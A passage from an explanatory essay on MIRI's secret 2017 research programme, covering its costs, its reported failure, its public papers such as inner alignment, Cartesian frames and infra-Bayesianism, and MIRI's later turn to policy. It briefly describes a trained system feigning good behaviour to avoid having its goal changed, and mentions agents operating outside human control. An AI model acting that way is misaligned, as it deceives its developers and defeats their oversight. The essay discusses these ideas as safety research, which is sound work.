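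This is candid, and it suits donors who are content to back the people and accept many failures. But it justifies the policy by the need for flexibility rather than by danger, and nearly any charity could claim to need flexibility. Larks had been willing to accept that a dangerous idea might have to stay secret, but a donor with his concerns would find it harder to accept that MIRI shouldn't have to account for each project.

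### The costs MIRI expected and one it did not list

Soares had expected nondisclosure to make fundraising harder, and it lost MIRI at least one committed supporter, Larks. The effect on total donations is unclear. MIRI's 2018 fundraiser raised nearly twice its main target, though some donors may have decided before thinking much about the new policy. Soares also expected MIRI to lose useful feedback, and Kwa's late conversation with an outside researcher is the clearest example. The long discussions about where ideas came from match his warning that privacy would take effort. It is harder to tell how many recruits MIRI lost, because people who never applied have little reason to write about it.

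The drawbacks he listed all involved people outside MIRI, apart from the general effort of keeping things private. He did not mention barriers between MIRI's own researchers. One of his main arguments for secrecy was that colleagues could talk more freely in private, but Taylor's colleagues could not ask what she was working on, and Kwa's mentor withheld most of his thinking from the team he was advising. If such restrictions were common, the policy sometimes prevented the open conversation it was supposed to protect.

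This testimony doesn't show how common these experiences were. Kwa and Taylor were both unhappy with parts of their time at MIRI, which gave them a reason to write that satisfied researchers lacked. But anyone with a detailed complaint about secret research would have had to withhold the details. None of these witnesses describes working on the 2017 programme after the announcement, when the rule applied most fully, so there are no accounts from the people who could best say whether secrecy helped them think.

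## What came of the research, 2017 to 2026

Towards the end of each year, MIRI told donors how it thought the research was going. In 2018 it was optimistic. MIRI (2018) listed several recent results from Agent Foundations and called them relatively small next to two papers it expected to publish, one by Soares on tiling agents and "The Inner Alignment Problem" by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors.

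### "Steady progress" in 2019

By December 2019 MIRI had hired eight of the ten or so researchers it wanted. A ninth would start in February 2020 and bring the research team to 20. MIRI estimated its 2019 spending at about $6 million, above the range it had forecast, and planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021 (MIRI, 2019).

Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected, but he had "a sense of steady progress" and felt less confused each week than the week before. He and his colleagues would stare at a difficulty for hours, realise that they had been thinking about it wrongly, and come away understanding it better. He gave a rough example in which they noticed that order theory, the study of relations such as "comes before" and "is part of", was the right tool for three seemingly unrelated problems, which he did not name. A mathematician who sees that a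 list of numbers and a list of building jobs both have this kind of structure can use the same theorems for both.

He was disappointed to have spent so much of the time deconfusing himself and improving his frameworks, and had expected exciting results by then. He still expected some "reasonably soon", though he warned that years can pass between sizeable results in such research. Donors gave less than they had the year before. According to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), the campaign raised $601,120 towards a goal of $1 million.

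### "Largely failed"

A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". In a statement that MIRI (2020) included in its annual review, he described it as an attempt to find practical foundations for alignable AI without relying on gradient descent. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

Feeling less confused is an unreliable measure of progress in deconfusion. Soares felt less confused every week of 2019 and took this as a sign that results were coming. He may well have been less confused, but he couldn't tell from the feeling whether he was becoming less confused about things that would lead to an alignable AI.

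Soares did not know why the project had failed, but he named three possible causes: MIRI had carried it out badly, the domain was inherently difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. If MIRI carried out a good plan badly, a better-run team should try it again. If the domain is very hard, another team might succeed with many more years. If the theory is wrong, repeating the attempt would be a waste of time.

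To judge whether the theory or its execution was at fault, an outsider would need to know what the researchers built and how it failed. Programs that did everything the theory required and still couldn't solve small problems would cast doubt on the theory. A clear design that nobody managed to turn into working code would suggest poor execution. MIRI's reports from 2019 and 2020 describe neither the designs nor the experiments, so outsiders have only Soares's assessment. Publishing the records might not settle the question, since Soares had seen them and was still unsure, but people with different assumptions could look for anything he had missed.

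Not knowing the cause also makes it harder to decide whether publishing the notes would be safe. If the theory was wrong, the notes are probably harmless and would save others from repeating the mistake. If MIRI only carried it out badly, the notes might still help somebody build a powerful system, as MIRI originally feared.

Soares said MIRI stopped the work partly because he thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard alignment seemed. The research team had doubled in two years, so the slow pace is weak evidence against MIRI's belief that more engineers would speed up the work. The evidence is weak because new staff take time to learn and nobody knows how slow the work would have been without them. The pandemic does not obviously explain the slow pace, because MIRI moved many of its researchers to rural houses in 2020 and reported that research there felt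 faster, with shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction. The biggest of these changes was giving up on the 2017 programme.

Some people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. A few researchers tried to rescue the programme, others moved to different experiments, and some left. MIRI kept supporting the work on a smaller scale through 2021 and 2022.

### What the programme cost

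MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, partly because it was moving staff and taking precautions against COVID-19. It later reported spending $7.7 million that year, its highest yearly total between 2019 and 2023. During 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and about $1.1 million from other donors. Because it had this support and no settled plan to present, MIRI did not hold a fundraiser that winter.

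MIRI spent about $19 million from 2017 to 2020. The failed programme was its largest focus in those years but cost less than that, because the total also covered Agent Foundations, recruitment and administration.

The MIRI employee who answered a donor's questions on the EA Forum in late 2025 also called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". The employee thought an ambitious research push in "2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". Going by those dates, the push could be the end of the 2017 programme or something MIRI tried straight afterwards.

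### What the failure tested

The programme depended on several bets at once. Researchers had to be able to find clearer concepts, and then turn them into a new foundation for optimization without gradient descent. Engineers had to speed this up, and the team had to finish in private before AGI arrived. If these were four independent bets, each with a 70% chance, all of them would come out right only about a quarter of the time:

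0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

The numbers are only an illustration, but they show why the programme's failure is weak evidence about any one of the bets. The failure counts most heavily against the combined claim that this team could build new foundations in roughly four years. It barely tests whether clearer concepts would help people align neural networks, because the programme was trying to avoid building AI that way.

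MIRI's leaders said that their disappointment had not made them less pessimistic about other people's proposals. This is consistent, since the failure of one plan doesn't make another better. But they had judged the failed plan more promising than the alternatives, so a donor could reasonably trust their judgement of the alternatives a little less afterwards.

### What MIRI published

Most of the research MIRI published in 2019 and 2020 came from other projects. MIRI warned that this research did not represent its work as a whole, so readers cannot use it to estimate the quality of the private work.

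MIRI had promised two papers in 2018. Hubinger's came out in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Soares had probably not published his, on tiling agents, by the time of MIRI's 2020 review. Neither that review nor the 2019 one includes it among the publications it highlights. Those lists were not meant to be complete, but MIRI would probably have included a result it had presented as one of its most substantial.

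"Risks from Learned Optimization" addressed a confusion about what people mean by a trained system's goal. Suppose developers train a robot to leave mazes, and the exit in every training maze is a green door. The robot might learn to look for exits or to look for green doors, and it would get the same score either way. But in a maze that also had a green cupboard, a robot that had learned to look for green doors could go to the cupboard instead of the exit. The paper called the problem of making a trained system's own goal match the one its developers trained it on "inner alignment", and the separate problem of choosing the right training goal "outer alignment". Soares had made much the same point using evolution as an example, but the paper gave people separate words for the two problems. It also discussed the more worrying possibility that a system might behave well during training because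 it understands that the developers would otherwise change its goal.

Garrabrant, a co-author, thought the paper was about as important as "Embedded Agency" for explaining what makes alignment difficult. MIRI said that writing it had clarified its own thinking, and was extremely happy with the research the paper had prompted elsewhere. The paper is better evidence for the value of deconfusion than anything MIRI has reported from the 2017 programme. It was public, it needed no new foundation for optimization, and its distinction applies to the ordinary neural networks that the programme had hoped to replace.

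In 2020 MIRI considered Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism its most interesting public work. Cartesian frames address a confusion about where an agent ends and the rest of the world begins. Older models assume a fixed agent that receives inputs and sends outputs through a fixed channel, as Alexei does with his screen and controller. A Cartesian frame is a table instead. The rows are the ways the agent could be, the columns are the ways everything else could be, and each cell describes the world that results. For a woman leaving the house, it might look like this:

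| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| Never take it | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Take it only if it is raining | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Take it only if it is sunny | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |

She has only the top two rows if she can't check the weather, and all four if she can look out of the window. The frame doesn't need an input channel, because being able to see the rain means having the extra rows. A researcher can also draw the boundary elsewhere, perhaps by treating the woman's bad memory as part of her surroundings, and compare what the woman controls in each version. Being able to move the boundary suits Emmy, who has no clean boundary around her.

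Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is about how to reason when the truth may not be among your hypotheses. Standard learning theory usually assumes that one of the reasoner's hypotheses describes the world correctly. Emmy can't rely on this, because the world is too big to fit in her head. Kosoy and Appel represent a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can leave some things open. The agent then picks the action with the best expected result in the worst case.

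Suppose you know only that the chance of rain is somewhere between 30% and 60%. You can take $4, or a ticket that pays $10 if it rains. In the worst case the ticket is worth

0.3 × $10 = $3

so this sort of agent takes the $4. An agent that settled on the middle figure of 45% would value the ticket at $4.50 and choose it. The full theory is more complicated, but MIRI liked it because it seemed to apply to many different problems, including several from "Embedded Agency".

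These frameworks are real progress on the puzzles MIRI had set out in public, though developers could not use either to give a neural network the right goals. Other people can also continue the work, whereas nobody outside MIRI could continue the 2017 programme in the same way. An update from ALTER (2024), an Israeli research organisation, mentioned a researcher who was still working on infra-Bayesian approaches and had recently applied them to the interpretation of quantum physics. That work was not part of ALTER, which was splitting it off more fully.

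In December 2018, a month after the announcement, MIRI's Demski turned against the approach he had been using, which treats learning and decision-making as separate problems. He explained his new view in a series of public posts over the next two years, one of which reinterprets logical induction. The posts show what he gave up and why, so readers can judge the change for themselves.

### Agent Foundations after 2020

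Some readers took the 2020 announcement to mean that MIRI was giving up on Agent Foundations. A MIRI employee corrected them in an online discussion, explaining that the institute was scaling back the work it had begun in 2017 but was still working on Agent Foundations and embedded agency. In its newsletter, MIRI had announced cuts only to the directions described in the 2018 post.

Agent Foundations outlasted the newer programme by more than three years, until MIRI ended it in 2024 as part of a much larger change of strategy.

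### From research to policy

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It would continue some research but would probably put policy and public communication first. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the institute had become relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

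MIRI had polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, and their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. Policymakers had also taken the danger from AI more seriously than MIRI expected. Chuck Schumer, the US Senate majority leader, opened one AI forum by asking everyone present how likely they thought doomsday was.

In 2018 Soares had hoped that a small group could clear up the main confusions in time. He and Yudkowsky still thought the field lacked the understanding it needed, but they no longer expected today's researchers to supply it. They wanted humanity to find ways of making people smarter first, and to leave alignment to those people. One staff member disagreed in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term.

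In June 2024 MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that such work could yield significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as a separate group with its own funding, but decided it was best to part ways. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By then he had been out of a job for over a month, and discussions about the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

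On LessWrong, a reader argued that pausing AI is useful because it gives people time to do something, and asked why MIRI wouldn't support those who were trying to. A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and that it was good for Agent Foundations to exist, but that MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep paying for it. Another reader drafted an open letter against the decision but never published it. After talking to the team, this reader decided that its members would be better off raising their own money and choosing their own research than staying at an institute that did not believe in their work.

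### MIRI in 2025 and 2026

Soares and Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and promoting it became MIRI's main public activity. MIRI continued technical alignment research on a small scale. Duleba (2026), in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, wrote that MIRI had never stopped this research but now focused mostly on communications and policy. Duleba had run MIRI's communications team and left early in 2026.

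MIRI could have afforded more research. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported that the winter campaign had raised $3.4 million, including matching funds, towards a goal of $6 million. MIRI then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together these gifts roughly tripled its reserves.

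Much of the research MIRI now publishes is about governance. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a channel for AI news and analysis, and mentioned six new papers by its Technical Governance Team for a workshop at a major machine learning conference. Recent posts on the team's *MIRI TGT Blog* discuss how to verify what people do with AI chips, and whether a smaller disaster would persuade society to act.

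MIRI's view of the danger has become starker. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI wrote that its research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. In October 2026, Soares put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 50%. He wanted governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems, as IBTimes UK reported in *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026).

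Part of the argument for deconfusion remains in MIRI's 2024 policy. MIRI wanted governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity's understanding had "drastically changed", which would require somebody to do the research.

In the 2018 post, Soares listed "we could just unplug it" among the muddled remarks of 1998. In late 2026 MIRI published a memo answering the suggestion that a company or government could simply pull the plug on a rogue AI agent. The memo warns that agents will probably soon be able to operate outside human control. If the remark was confused, many people still share that confusion. They may also reasonably disagree with MIRI about how long a switch would keep working, and clearer concepts alone would not resolve that disagreement.

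MIRI has said much less about the private research. Its 2024 strategy statement repeated Soares's verdict but did not describe what the researchers had tried. A reader of the June 2024 newsletter asked for a post-mortem on Agent Foundations. A post-mortem on the 2017 programme would tell people far more, because they can already read much of the Agent Foundations work and draw their own conclusions.

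### Deconfusion outside MIRI

Researchers who work on agent foundations outside MIRI still use the word "deconfusion." This kind of work continues at Dovetail, a small research group, among other places. A short wiki entry on deconfusion describes becoming less confused as one of the main goals of agent foundations. According to the entry, researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable but are still too confused to define them. This is close to what Soares wrote in 2018, but the entry includes no commitment to secrecy or to replacing gradient descent.

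Duleba began working full-time on alignment in January 2026, with John Wentworth. He studies "natural abstractions", the idea that different minds tend to arrive at many of the same concepts because of how the world is structured. She found that a few hours of his explanations gave her about a week's worth of material to study, much of which he had never properly written down. She planned to write it up and post it on LessWrong, partly because writing down what you think you know sometimes reveals gaps.
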